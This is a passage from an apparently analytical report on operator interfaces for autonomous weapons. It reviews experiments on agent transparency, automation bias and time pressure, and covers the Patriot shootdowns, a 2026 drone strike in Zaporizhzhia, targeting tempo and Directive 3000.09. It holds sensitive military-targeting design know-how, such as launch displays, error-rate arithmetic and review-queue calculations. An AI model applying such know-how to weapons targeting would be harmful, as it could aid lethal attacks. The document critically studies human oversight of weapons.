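In Endsley's theory, a person has to understand a situation before projecting how it will develop. Chen and colleagues do not think a display always needs all three levels, because the software can do the projecting. An operator in a hurry may need only the planned action and its likely outcome. They expect extra information to increase the operator's workload and calculated projections to offset some of the increase.

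Leaving out the reasoning is risky with weapons, though. If vehicle 3 is really a bus that the software has labelled a truck, the projection will still give the same time, place and chance of a hit, because the software calculates them from the wrong label. The operator would see a precise forecast of an attack on a truck, with nothing on the screen to suggest checking whether the vehicle is a truck.

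The forecast is easy to produce if the weapon follows written rules, because the software can read the next step from its plan. A neural network that turns images directly into steering commands has no such plan. Engineers would have to simulate its behavior, for instance by running the network on 200 possible continuations of the scene. If it strikes vehicle 3 in 170 of them, switches to vehicle 5 in 20 and breaks off in 10, the display can show 85%, 10% and 5%. These percentages are only as accurate as the simulated continuations, and they don't account for events that none of the continuations include, such as a bus stopping at the junction. Engineers also have to check the percentages against real outcomes, as they do with confidence scores.

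Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to raise trust. If the display reveals that a system is unreliable, operators should trust it less.

### Foresight without control

The levels cover two of the three properties that Puscas considers necessary for control. Showing the weapon's state and reasoning makes it observable, and showing the projection makes it predictable. No level covers directability, the operator's ability to influence the weapon, but Chen and colleagues mention it in a separate list of features of transparent automation, along with a "what if" mode in which operators compare possible solutions.

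Forecasting an attack is of little use if the operator can't stop it in time. Suppose a stop command takes two seconds to reach the drone, the drone needs one second to turn away, and the operator needs five seconds to decide. The forecast then has to appear at least eight seconds before the drone can no longer break off. A countdown to impact does not show this deadline, so an operator who sees "4 s" may believe there is still time. The countdown should instead run to the last moment when a stop command would work.

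Delegating more work to a weapon makes its behavior harder to predict. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) describes a model by Miller and Parasuraman in which relying on an agent reduces operators' workload but leaves them knowing less about the situation and about what the agent will do. Transparency is meant to make up for that loss without giving all the work back to the operator.

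### Identifying ships with a fallible adviser

Chan, a master's student at the University of Adelaide, tested the three levels on target identification. Twenty-seven staff of DST Group, most with little or no experience of the task, had to decide whether ships near Australia were friendly, neutral or suspect. An agent recommended an answer based on data from a drone's camera, radar and electronic sensor. The screen also showed data the agent did not have, from the ship's own radar and from the identification signals that vessels broadcast.

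At level 1, coloured marks showed whether the ship's appearance, movement and electronic emissions suggested a threat. Level 2 added text giving the agent's reasons, and level 3 added text with projections. Every participant used all three versions, in different orders. With each version, they practised on two ships and then identified 20. The agent was wrong about six of the 20, always because it lacked some relevant data.

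| Measure | Level 1 | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 1, 2 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct recommendations accepted | 84% | 94% | 98% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected and the ship correctly identified | 83% | 76% | 81% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 14% | 22% | 15% |
| Time to accept a correct recommendation | 24.8 s | 24.0 s | 27.4 s |
| Time to reject a wrong one correctly | 25.6 s | 33.1 s | 33.0 s |

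These averages imply that people identified about 84% of the ships correctly with the plainest display and 93% with the fullest, compared with 70% for the agent alone. Nearly all of this gain came from people rejecting fewer correct recommendations. The changes in the second and third rows were not significant, so the fuller displays did not detectably help people catch the agent's mistakes, which matter most for a weapon.

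Sensitivity (d') still rose, from 1.99 to 2.66. In Chan's analysis, d' measures how well people told correct recommendations from wrong ones, and it rises if they accept more correct ones without accepting more wrong ones. The criterion fell from about 0 to −0.34, meaning people became more willing to accept the agent's recommendations, whether correct or wrong.

The mistakes may have been hard to catch because of how the task was designed. The agent's reasons were accurate but incomplete, and the fact that contradicted them was elsewhere on the screen, so more text about the drone's observations could not have revealed it. A line such as "conflicts with broadcast identity" might have helped, but the software would have needed the broadcast data to produce it, and could then have used the data for the recommendation too. Chan suggests instead that people want a stronger argument before they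 overrule an agent that has given its reasons. This fits the extra seven seconds they took to reject a wrong recommendation.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on mistakes. Each person saw only six wrong recommendations per display, so the averages for correct rejection are uncertain by several percentage points, and even a real change of ten points might have gone undetected. Level 3 never appeared without level 2, so the experiment did not test whether a plan and a forecast would be enough without reasons, as Chen and colleagues suggest for urgent decisions. The forecasts also did not include uncertainty.

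Participants trusted the agent's analysis of the data more than its decisions. This was justified because the analysis was always accurate, while only 70% of the decisions were. The experiment measured acceptance and trust, but not whether participants could predict what the agent would recommend for the next ship. A person can accept an agent's answers at the right times without being able to predict any of them.

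### Questions about the past

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested a forecast more directly, using a simulated robot vehicle that accompanied soldiers. Forty-five students in three groups of 15 watched a display of the vehicle moving along a route. The first group saw icons for the state of its battery, sensors, mechanics and communications. The second also saw map zones that could help or hinder the vehicle, such as rough terrain or areas that might be shelled. The third saw all of this plus the vehicle's expected state at the end of the route, and fainter symbols where information was uncertain.

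The display stopped regularly, and the students answered eight questions about what was going on. The report's summary says the groups' answers did not differ significantly, but its results section is less clear. On four questions that all groups could answer, an overall test was significant (p = 0.014), even though the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76% and no follow-up comparison found a difference. Different groups did better on different questions. For example, the first group was best at saying which icons were green, and the second at saying which had last changed for the worse. There was no sign of a difference (p = 0.98) between the second and third groups, which differed only in the forecast and the uncertainty.

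This is weak evidence against forecasts, because none of the eight questions were about where the vehicle would go or what condition it would arrive in. They were about which icons were green now, which hazard the vehicle had last passed and how often the display had stopped. It isn't clear how a forecast would help students answer these.

More information did not always increase the students' trust either. On one questionnaire, trust rose from 57.2 to 60.7 points in the group with map zones and fell slightly in the other two. If the uncertain symbols made the third group a little more doubtful, they may have worked as intended, but with 15 people per group the change could also be due to chance.

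### Why other experiments disagree

Chan's review of earlier work shows how much the effects of transparency vary. Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people use an agent's advice to plan routes for several unmanned vehicles. Helldin (2014) had defence personnel classify targets with no support, with the software's proposal, or with its proposal and the reasons for it.

| Experiment | Quality of decisions | Time | Workload |
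| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercado and colleagues, route planning | Better, whether the agent was right or wrong | No increase | No increase |
| Helldin, target classification | Better | Longer | Higher |
| Chan, ship identification | Better when the agent was right | Longer when rejecting a wrong recommendation | No increase overall |

Participants took longer with explanations in both experiments on identifying targets, which is closer to a weapon operator's work than route planning is. The version of Helldin's display that gave reasons also put far more on the screen than the other two, and participants said that more training would have made them faster and more accurate. Some of the delay may therefore have come from a crowded, unfamiliar display.

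The benefit can also depend on how busy the operator is. In Rovira and colleagues' study of surveillance tasks, extra information about the context improved decisions only when demand was high. We would expect the opposite if busy operators had no time to read it, but the result may differ when they have only a few seconds per ship instead of Chan's half-minute.

Showing uncertainty seems to make people more cautious. Chan reports that Riveiro and colleagues found it reduced operators' attempts to make a final identification, without taking more time or effort. Selkowitz and colleagues found that it made people warier of letting an agent decide and act. An operator who leaves a doubtful object unidentified may have prevented a wrong attack, even though a designer who counts completed identifications would record the drop in attempts as a failure.

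### What to show before contact ends

All of these experiments involved people who could watch the system at work. If jamming or distance will cut the link after launch, the operator has to do all of the foreseeing beforehand, and a forecast of one attack is no longer possible because the weapon has not yet found a target. The display can instead describe which attacks are possible. For a drone sent to search for trucks, it might show:

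- Targets: military trucks. In tests the software also accepted 6 of 200 buses and 11 of 40 crane trucks.
- Not tested: farm machinery, snow.
- Area: 4 km by 5 km, outlined on the map. May continue up to 300 m outside to finish an attack.
- Active from 14:00 to 14:30, then flies to the recovery point and lands.
- Last chance to stop it: 14:02.

Even if the software's error rate stays the same, the area and the duration affect the number of wrong attacks as well as where and when they may happen. Suppose the software accepts 80% of military trucks and 0.5% of all other vehicles. Four military trucks are parked in the area, and 400 other vehicles an hour drive through it. If the drone looks at each vehicle once, then in half an hour it will find about three trucks and one other vehicle that meet its conditions for an attack. In two hours it will find the same three trucks and about four other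 vehicles. If the operator widens the area to include a main road with 2,000 other vehicles an hour, about five vehicles on that road will wrongly meet the conditions in half an hour.

A long mission also makes the planning photograph less useful. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second can reach the area from 18 kilometres away within half an hour. Fields that were empty in a photograph taken at 14:00 may no longer be empty when the drone arrives at 14:25, so the display should show the usual traffic for that time of day, if it is known.

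A list of known confusions is useful only if the operator can apply it to the place on the map. With the "what if" mode that Chen and colleagues describe, the operator could drag a bus or a crane truck into the area and see how the software had treated similar vehicles in tests. Before launch, the same mode could test whether the operator can predict what the drone will attack, by showing ten test scenes and revealing the answer only after the operator has made a prediction. An operator who cannot say which of the vehicles in those scenes the drone would attack has a good reason not to send it. Neither Chan nor Boyce and colleagues tested decisions to launch, and it is unknown whether operators would act on such a result.

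### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The drone strike of 6 July 2026 is the clearest reported case in which operators had to predict a weapon's choice before launching it. The accounts below all relay the same *New York Times* investigation, so they do not independently confirm one another.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear a block of flats on its approach to the object that its software had reportedly picked at the petrol station. It hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

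The deaths, the date and the place are not in doubt, but the evidence that the drone chose its own target is more indirect. Ukrainian officials reported that it sent out no radio signals and carried a small, unencrypted Nvidia computer. They say the computer held images of the terrain, for navigation by landmarks, and code showing which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

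Nvidia confirmed that photographs showed one of its Jetson Orin computers. But the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* reports that the journalists had photographed computers from two other drones, which had come down intact. The confirmation therefore shows what hardware Russia was using in such drones, but not how this one chose its target.

The missing antenna proves little by itself, because a drone without one could be following a route programmed in advance. Antena 3's argument that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip is weaker than it sounds, because comparing the ground with stored images also takes computing power. So does the older "last mile" method, in which a person selects the target and software steers only the final approach. The code is the best evidence, and it shows what the drone could attack. The claim that the drone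 was heading for a propane tank when it hit the wall is an inference from what it had been trained to recognise.

Some of the coverage is less careful. Ruberry (2026) is headlined *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, although people had chosen the petrol station. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with such a system. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports her judgement as conditional on the findings being confirmed.

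If the findings are right, the drone killed people because it flew into a building. A launch display could have correctly listed the target type, the area, and the objects the system might mistake for targets without warning the operator of that risk. A forecast for a weapon out of contact has to include the flight path, the obstacles along it, and what lies below if the weapon comes down early.

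A better forecast would also not have protected the petrol station. A display can help operators avoid attacks they do not intend, but this attack appears to have been deliberate. Local air-defence officials say that Russia chose fuel pumps and propane tanks as targets in its tests, along with military recruitment centres.

### Software that changes after training

Tom's Hardware reports that residents of Zaporizhzhia have since put plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. A drone with the same software may now behave differently there, and what its operators know about how it behaves, along with any list of objects it confused in earlier tests, is partly out of date. A drone specialist quoted by Antena 3 describes the drone as a tool that its makers trained in virtual reality before launch, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it kept learning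 afterwards.

Software that keeps learning can become more reliable and less predictable at the same time. For example, a detector might be right in 90 of 100 test scenes. An update corrects six of its ten mistakes but introduces two new ones, so it is now right in 94. An operator who had learned exactly which scenes the old version got wrong would now predict whether the software is right in only 92 scenes. In six of the other eight, the operator would distrust a correct answer. In the remaining two, which are a third of the new version's mistakes, the operator would trust a wrong one. A novice who expected the software to be right every time would predict 94 scenes correctly.

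Engineers can limit the damage if the changes come as separate updates. They can run the old and new versions on the same scenes and show operators the scenes where the results differ, which is much more useful than telling them that overall accuracy has improved. The display should show which version is running, and the test record beside each detection should come from that version. Repeating the tests on stored images is quick, but repeating the foresight test takes longer because operators have to take part. A force that updates its software every week may never finish a foresight test before the next update.

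Learning during a mission removes even this option. If six drones start with the same software and each adapts to its own sensor data, they may be running six different versions an hour later. An operator in contact with them could receive a warning when a drone's outputs on a few stored test scenes begin to change. Once contact ends, nobody can check, so the simplest way to keep a launch display accurate is to switch off learning before take-off. The drone then cannot adapt to snow or plastic sheets, but its operator can still rely on the tests of the version that was launched.

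## Time pressure, workload and deference to the machine

Operators who use a display well in a quiet laboratory may still use it badly on duty. Chan's participants identified one ship at a time and took about half a minute over each. An operator in combat may have only a few seconds, or a dozen targets at once, or six idle hours followed by a single urgent decision. These conditions make it harder to check the software, and the easiest response is to follow its recommendations.

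### Too little time to look

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (2021), people looked for target objects in luggage under low or high time pressure, sometimes with an automated aid. They were right 90.4% of the time under low pressure and 83.7% under high pressure. The miss rate rose by 9.4 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 4.

If the two groups were about the same size, these averages imply that sensitivity (d') fell from roughly 2.7 to 2.0, so the hurried group was worse at telling targets from harmless objects. The aid did not make up for this, since people across both groups were slightly less accurate with it (86.3%) than without it (88.3%).

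Losing a second matters much more in some decisions than in others. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) reviews experiments in which people judged whether two images showed the same face. Without a time limit, they usually took five or six seconds. In one experiment they were right almost 90% of the time after seeing the faces for two seconds, but only about 60% after a fifth of a second, when guessing would give 50%. An operator with ten seconds to decide has time to read an explanation that takes three seconds, but an operator with two seconds does not.

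The face-matching paper's title indicates that people under time pressure also relied more on the automation. This can be sensible, for example when an operator's accuracy drops from 90% to 60% while the software's stays at 80%. But an operator who follows the software is no longer a safeguard against its mistakes. Twenty of every hundred proposals are still wrong, and a person who approves each one in two seconds is unlikely to catch many of the errors.

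Showing people more of the software's reasoning does not appear to offset the harm done by high time pressure or by other tasks they have to do at the same time, according to earlier research reviewed in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025). A fuller display may still be better than a plain one when time is short.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

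Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, summarise the causes of both Patriot accidents, drawing on the British accident summary and on work by John Hawley, who studied the system for years. Failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment for telling friend from foe contributed to both accidents. An error in an automated decision aid set off a series of human and machine failures, which were more likely to end in a launch because defaulting to the automated settings was established practice.

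Mislabelling an aircraft as a missile also leaves the crew less time to discover the error. Suppose a radar detects an object 60 kilometres away, and the crew must fire at least 30 seconds before it arrives. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second would arrive in four minutes, which leaves three and a half minutes to decide. A missile flying at 1,000 metres per second would arrive in one minute, which leaves half a minute. A crew that believes the label "missile" will therefore hurry, even though it has three more minutes to decide.

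A display can counter this by showing the measured speed and the calculated arrival time next to the label. In the example, the crew would see "ballistic missile" beside a speed of 250 metres per second and could notice the contradiction in a second or two. The software has to calculate the arrival time from the object's measured movement. If it uses the typical speed of a missile instead, the arrival time will repeat the label's error but look like independent evidence that the label is right.

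The Patriot crews acted on wrong output, but crews can also disregard correct output. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use USS Vincennes as an example. They overstate the case by saying that Aegis had correctly identified the airliner, but its data did show the climb that the crew missed. A force that responds to the Patriot accidents by teaching its crews to distrust the system may therefore only replace one kind of accident with the other.

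### Long watches beside a reliable system

A supervised weapon may go for days without a decision for its operator to make. People tend to detect fewer rare signals as a watch goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Automation also changes the person's job from doing the task to watching for deviations and taking over when something fails. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, a 2019 paper on air traffic control, describes a related mistake by designers, the "substitution myth", which is the belief that automation takes over a piece of human work and leaves the rest as it was.

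Better software makes these failures rarer, so the operator gets less practice in noticing them. An operator who reviews 20 proposals per shift sees an average of two wrong ones per shift if the software is right 90% of the time. If it is right 99.5% of the time, the operator sees an average of one wrong proposal every ten shifts, after approving about 199 correct ones.

The more of a task automation takes over, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. Onnasch and colleagues call this the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found a similar pattern in research on automation bias. People made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

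More accurate software can reduce the number of mistakes that get through even if operators catch a smaller share of them. If software is right 90% of the time and the operator catches 60% of its mistakes, four wrong proposals in every hundred get through. If better software is right 99% of the time and the operator catches only 20% of its mistakes, an average of 0.8 in every hundred get through. But a force may respond to better software by processing more targets. If it processes 1,000 proposals where it used to process 100, eight wrong ones get through instead of four.

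A machine's advice can also influence people after they stop using it. In an experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people classified images with advice from a biased AI and then without it. They kept making the errors they had picked up from the AI, and did so no less often as they continued. The bias also extended to ambiguous images that mixed both classes equally. An operator who switches off a detector that mistakes some buses for trucks may similarly keep making the same mistake.

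### Many targets at once

In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (2020), people supervised several drones in a simulation. They managed three fairly well but found more than six difficult, partly because they had to watch how the drones affected each other as well as each drone separately. The paper calls this growth in complexity exponential, but if only pairs of drones interact, the number of pairs among n drones is n(n − 1)/2, which gives three pairs for three drones and fifteen for six. Directing teams of drones instead of single ones reduced the operators' load, though an operator who directs a team probably sees less of what each drone is doing.

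Operators who review targets one at a time face a different limit. In early 2026, the United States claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a single person reviewing 1,000 targets in sequence would have had about 86 seconds for each, without a break. The number of reviewers and the review procedure are not public. The 86 seconds therefore show what the tempo would mean under one assumption, and other assumptions give very different results:

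| Assumption | Time per target |
| --- | --- |
| One reviewer, working for 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| One reviewer, all targets arriving within 4 hours | 14 seconds |
| 20 reviewers always on duty, one for each target | 29 minutes |
| 20 reviewers always on duty, two for each target | 14 minutes |

Planners may also have reviewed many of the targets days or weeks before the strikes, which would have given them more time, although the information would have been older. But reviewers also spend time on proposals they reject. If they reject one in five, they must review 1,250 proposals to get 1,000 targets, which cuts the time for each from 86 seconds to 69.

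The known facts about the American software concern the speed and staffing of the whole process. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US Central Command used Maven extensively against Iran, and that information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Before 2026, the 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven to match, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Neither comparison measures how long anyone looked at a particular target.

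Claims about review times can also be wrong. Early reports on Lavender, Israeli software that generated targeting recommendations in Gaza, said operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect and that Israel's use of the software reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. If so, the decisive choice was the confidence threshold commanders set in advance, and a better display for the reviewer would have done little to change it.

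An average time per target also hides the queue. Suppose proposals reach one reviewer at random moments, 86.4 seconds apart on average, and each review takes s seconds. The reviewer is then busy for a share ρ = s/86.4 of the time, and the average proposal waits

W = ρs / (2(1 − ρ))

If each review takes 60 seconds, the average wait is 68 seconds. If it takes 80 seconds, which is still less than 86.4, the average wait is about 500 seconds, long enough for a truck moving at 10 metres per second to travel five kilometres. The extra 20 seconds per target create a long backlog and out-of-date positions, and a reviewer who sees the backlog growing has a strong reason to check less. If a second reviewer takes half of the proposals, the average wait for an 80-second review drops to about 35 seconds.

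### How readily people give way

People often follow a machine's advice even when they have plenty of time. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile in the simulation.

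When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment, with 135 people, and in 67.3% in the second, with 423 people online. They almost never changed an answer when the robot agreed. In the first experiment, participants were initially right 72.1% of the time, but only 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In the second, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

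In the first experiment, at least, participants did not follow the robot completely blindly. The averages imply that they gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. The same calculation for the second experiment gives 70% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones, which contradicts the paper's finding that participants there were also less likely to give up right answers. This casts doubt on the exact loss of accuracy in the second experiment, but not on the high rate of reversals.

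Reversing an answer could also be reasonable, given what a participant believed about the robot. Participants in the first experiment were on average 55% confident in their initial answers. If someone is 55% sure and believes the robot is right 75% of the time, then when it disagrees, the odds that the person is right are (0.55 × 0.25)/(0.45 × 0.75), or 0.41 to 1, which is a probability of 29%. The mistake is believing that the robot is right 75% of the time, and participants had no good way to discover this because nobody told them which answers had been correct. The robot had only introduced itself as fallible, which is much less useful than a tested error rate.

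The experiment's implications for weapons are also limited because it tested memory for a symbol more than recognition of a target, and Holbrook and colleagues state that it does not resemble real military procedures. Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which is mildly reassuring. Making the robot more human-like had little effect, since participants deferred in 65% of cases even to a plain machine that replied in a text box.

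People's own accounts of machine advice can give a different impression. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of advice on moral decisions in a military setting, participants often said they did not trust a computer's morals, and none described following the robot blindly. People may be more sceptical of a machine's advice about right and wrong than of its advice about what an image shows. They may also defer to a machine without noticing.

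Horowitz and Kahn tested a task closer to target recognition. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right half the time. When participants received advice, they changed their answer in 23% of cases. The advice disagreed with them about half the time, so if they rarely changed an answer that the adviser supported, they switched in roughly 46% of disagreements.

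The main finding was that willingness to change an answer on the AI's advice depended on how much people knew about AI. It rose from 20% among those with the least background to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little. But the measure includes changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so it does not show that people in the middle made more mistakes. Background in AI also explained very little of the difference between people.

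The participants had good reason to accept advice. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A trained operator would be much more accurate without advice.

### Cadets compared with the public

Kahn and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They counted how often participants switched to the AI's wrong answer in the easier rounds:

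| | Public | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate) | 18% | 8% |

The last row is more useful for judging a safeguard, because people can follow wrong advice only in rounds where the advice is wrong. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with "extensive testing and training" as for one still in testing, whereas the public made almost no distinction.

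Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, which gave them a better reason to keep their answers. The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The surveys were also three years apart, and only 45% of the cadets invited took part. The cadets were answering a questionnaire for a little course credit, so the result may not hold for a tired operator at the end of a night shift.

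The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is misleading. Only about half of the rounds contained correct advice, so people would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include everyone who kept their answer, even those who had been right from the start, so it cannot show that cadets are as averse to good advice as everyone else.

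### Asking for the operator's judgement first

One proposed remedy is to have operators commit to a judgement before they see the software's. This requires them to look at the target themselves, and a supervisor can later see how often they changed their minds and whether the changes were right.

Having operators give their own answer before they see the machine's advice may not help much. Participants in all the experiments above did this, and many still abandoned their answer. None of the experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so answering first may still have helped somewhat. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that made people think before accepting AI advice reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals.

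The remedy is also awkward to apply to a target display. An operator who sees a box around a truck already knows that the software has detected something there, so the display would have to withhold the box until the operator had searched the image. That would remove the box's main benefit. A compromise is to show the box without a label and have the operator name the object before the label appears. This keeps the help with searching and makes the identification more independent, but it takes several seconds that a crew under missile attack doesn't have.

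### Required steps before release

Designers can also prevent a weapon from firing until the operator completes certain steps. The Canadian researcher Ming Hou developed an engagement aid of this kind, along with a model of trust called IMPACTS. For the truck in the earlier examples, the operator might have to enter the vehicle type, confirm that the truck is inside the permitted area, look at an image less than ten seconds old, and mark any people nearby.

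The benefit of a step depends on what it makes the operator do. Ticking a box labelled "target confirmed" takes one click and can become a habit within a day, whereas marking every person within 50 metres is harder to do without looking at the image. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti that supports this distinction. In that review, the most effective designs against automation bias made people engage critically with the output and verify it independently, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

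Four required steps of five seconds each add 20 seconds per target, or more than five and a half hours for 1,000 targets. A force that introduces these steps without adding reviewers or reducing the tempo will create a backlog like the one calculated above, and operators will probably start completing the steps without thinking. Required steps protect people only if the weapon holds its fire until the operator finishes them, because if it fires unless stopped, each step delays the operator's veto.

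### Detail on request

If a full explanation takes too long to read, the display could show it only when the operator asks. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 73 and 88 students, who had about half a minute to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. Software recommended one of them and was right 80% of the time. The plain display showed how much weight the software gave to speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. The fuller one also showed how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain on the route, it had taken into account.

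When students could choose between the two displays, they opened the fuller one in only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. In the first experiment, 16% of students never opened it, as did 24% in the second. Students opened it more often for missions they considered difficult, but a larger penalty for mistakes made no significant difference (40% against 37%). Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate than either display did on its own.

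Letting operators request more detail is a weak remedy because they request it when they feel unsure, and an incorrect high-confidence label on a clear image may not make them feel unsure.

Tatasciore and colleagues also combined these results with those of their earlier experiments on the same task. Across all six experiments, people with the fuller display accepted more correct recommendations, decided faster and reported less workload. They did not reject more of the wrong recommendations, and they became more inclined to agree with the software. Chan found the same pattern, but in that experiment the evidence against the agent was elsewhere on the screen. In Tatasciore's experiments, the fuller display often contained the evidence. If the software had not accounted for rain, for example, its chart had no rain symbol. Students still didn't catch more mistakes, so showing people the evidence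 does not always help them notice when the software is wrong.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), a systematic review, includes more favourable studies, in which people with more transparent systems accepted more correct proposals and rejected more wrong ones. But *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) mentions research in which transparency made people less accurate because they agreed with the automation too often. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), which used a similar vehicle task, showing people the software's confidence did not improve their accuracy.

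### Limits on tempo

A force can also limit how many proposals reach each reviewer. It could set a maximum number per hour, send the excess to other reviewers, or let a proposal lapse if nobody examines it in time. When a proposal lapses, the force loses the target, but reviewers are kept from approving an old proposal in a hurry.

Judging by the queue calculation, such a limit should leave reviewers some idle time, because a reviewer who is busy 93% of the time, as with the 80-second reviews, has no spare capacity when several proposals arrive together. None of the experiments described here tested a limit on tempo, so its effect on wrong approvals is unknown. A minimum viewing time per target is easier to enforce but weaker, because an operator can wait 30 seconds without looking at the image.

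Training does not remove the need for these limits, because if targets arrive every 14 seconds, even a well-trained operator has no more than 14 seconds for each. The cadets' results suggest that training may still help, and Puscas expects operators to need more of it as weapons and their interfaces become more complex.

### Lessons from counter-drone systems

Operators who defend airports or bases against small drones face most of these problems together. They wait for long periods, receive many false alarms from birds, and may have only a few tens of seconds to respond once a real drone appears. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026) collects design lessons from trials of counter-drone systems by several manufacturers.

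Some of their recommendations reduce interruptions. Alerts should show both how serious and how certain a threat is, and the display should group alerts about the same object and limit how often they repeat. When the screen is crowded, the software should cluster low-priority objects and keep the labels of the main threats still. A "focus mode" would temporarily hide everything except the most important object. Operators should use this mode carefully because it could hide the kind of unmarked object that people overlooked in earlier experiments.

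Other recommendations make checking faster. Selecting an object should immediately point a camera at it. Each serious alert should show the latest image, a short track history and any radio identification in one window. A replay of the last 15 to 30 seconds would help an operator who was looking elsewhere when the object appeared. These features are promising because they help the operator reach independent evidence sooner, whereas a longer explanation only gives the operator more to read.

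Doroftei and colleagues say that quick access to the camera and the combined evidence had a clear, measurable effect. They publish no measurements and do not name the tested systems, so their recommendations are advice based on experience rather than experimental results. They propose measuring how long operators take to acknowledge an alert, point a camera at the object and reach a decision, along with the false-alarm rate and the number of objects the interface can handle before it slows down. None of these measures shows whether the operator's decision was right, so an operator who accepted every label without looking would still have excellent times.

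## What rules require of the display and how it can be tested

The main rules on autonomous weapons describe the display in words such as "understandable" and "transparent". None of them states how many of the software's mistakes an operator has to catch, or how quickly, so whoever approves a weapon has to turn these words into measurable requirements.

### The American directive

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), deals with the operator's screen more directly than the international texts do. It is internal policy, so it binds the department and the armed forces but is not a law. It sets three requirements for the interface:

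- Trained operators must find it readily understandable, for example because it clearly shows which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform.
- It must provide "transparent feedback on system status".
- It must give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

These requirements also cover semi-autonomous weapons, whose software may only point out targets for a person to select. They might not cover targeting software that runs separately from any weapon, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems.

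The original version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), required "traceable" feedback instead of "transparent" feedback. The current directive does not define "transparent", but the change suggests a shift from a record that someone can follow afterwards to information the operator can see while the system runs. The 2023 version also added the example of showing which actions the system will perform. A screen that marks a truck without showing whether the weapon is about to attack it does not provide that information.

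Another addition requires systems to have appropriate technologies and data sources that are "explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, connects this clause with the spread of deep neural networks, which are often hard to explain. But the clause does not require a saliency map, or any other explanation, on the operator's screen. The "relevant personnel" could be engineers, and a force could arguably comply by giving them a thorough technical file while the operator sees only a red diamond.

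The directive's central requirement is that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the new version for not clearing up ambiguities in the old one, including in this provision. The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but contains no thresholds itself.

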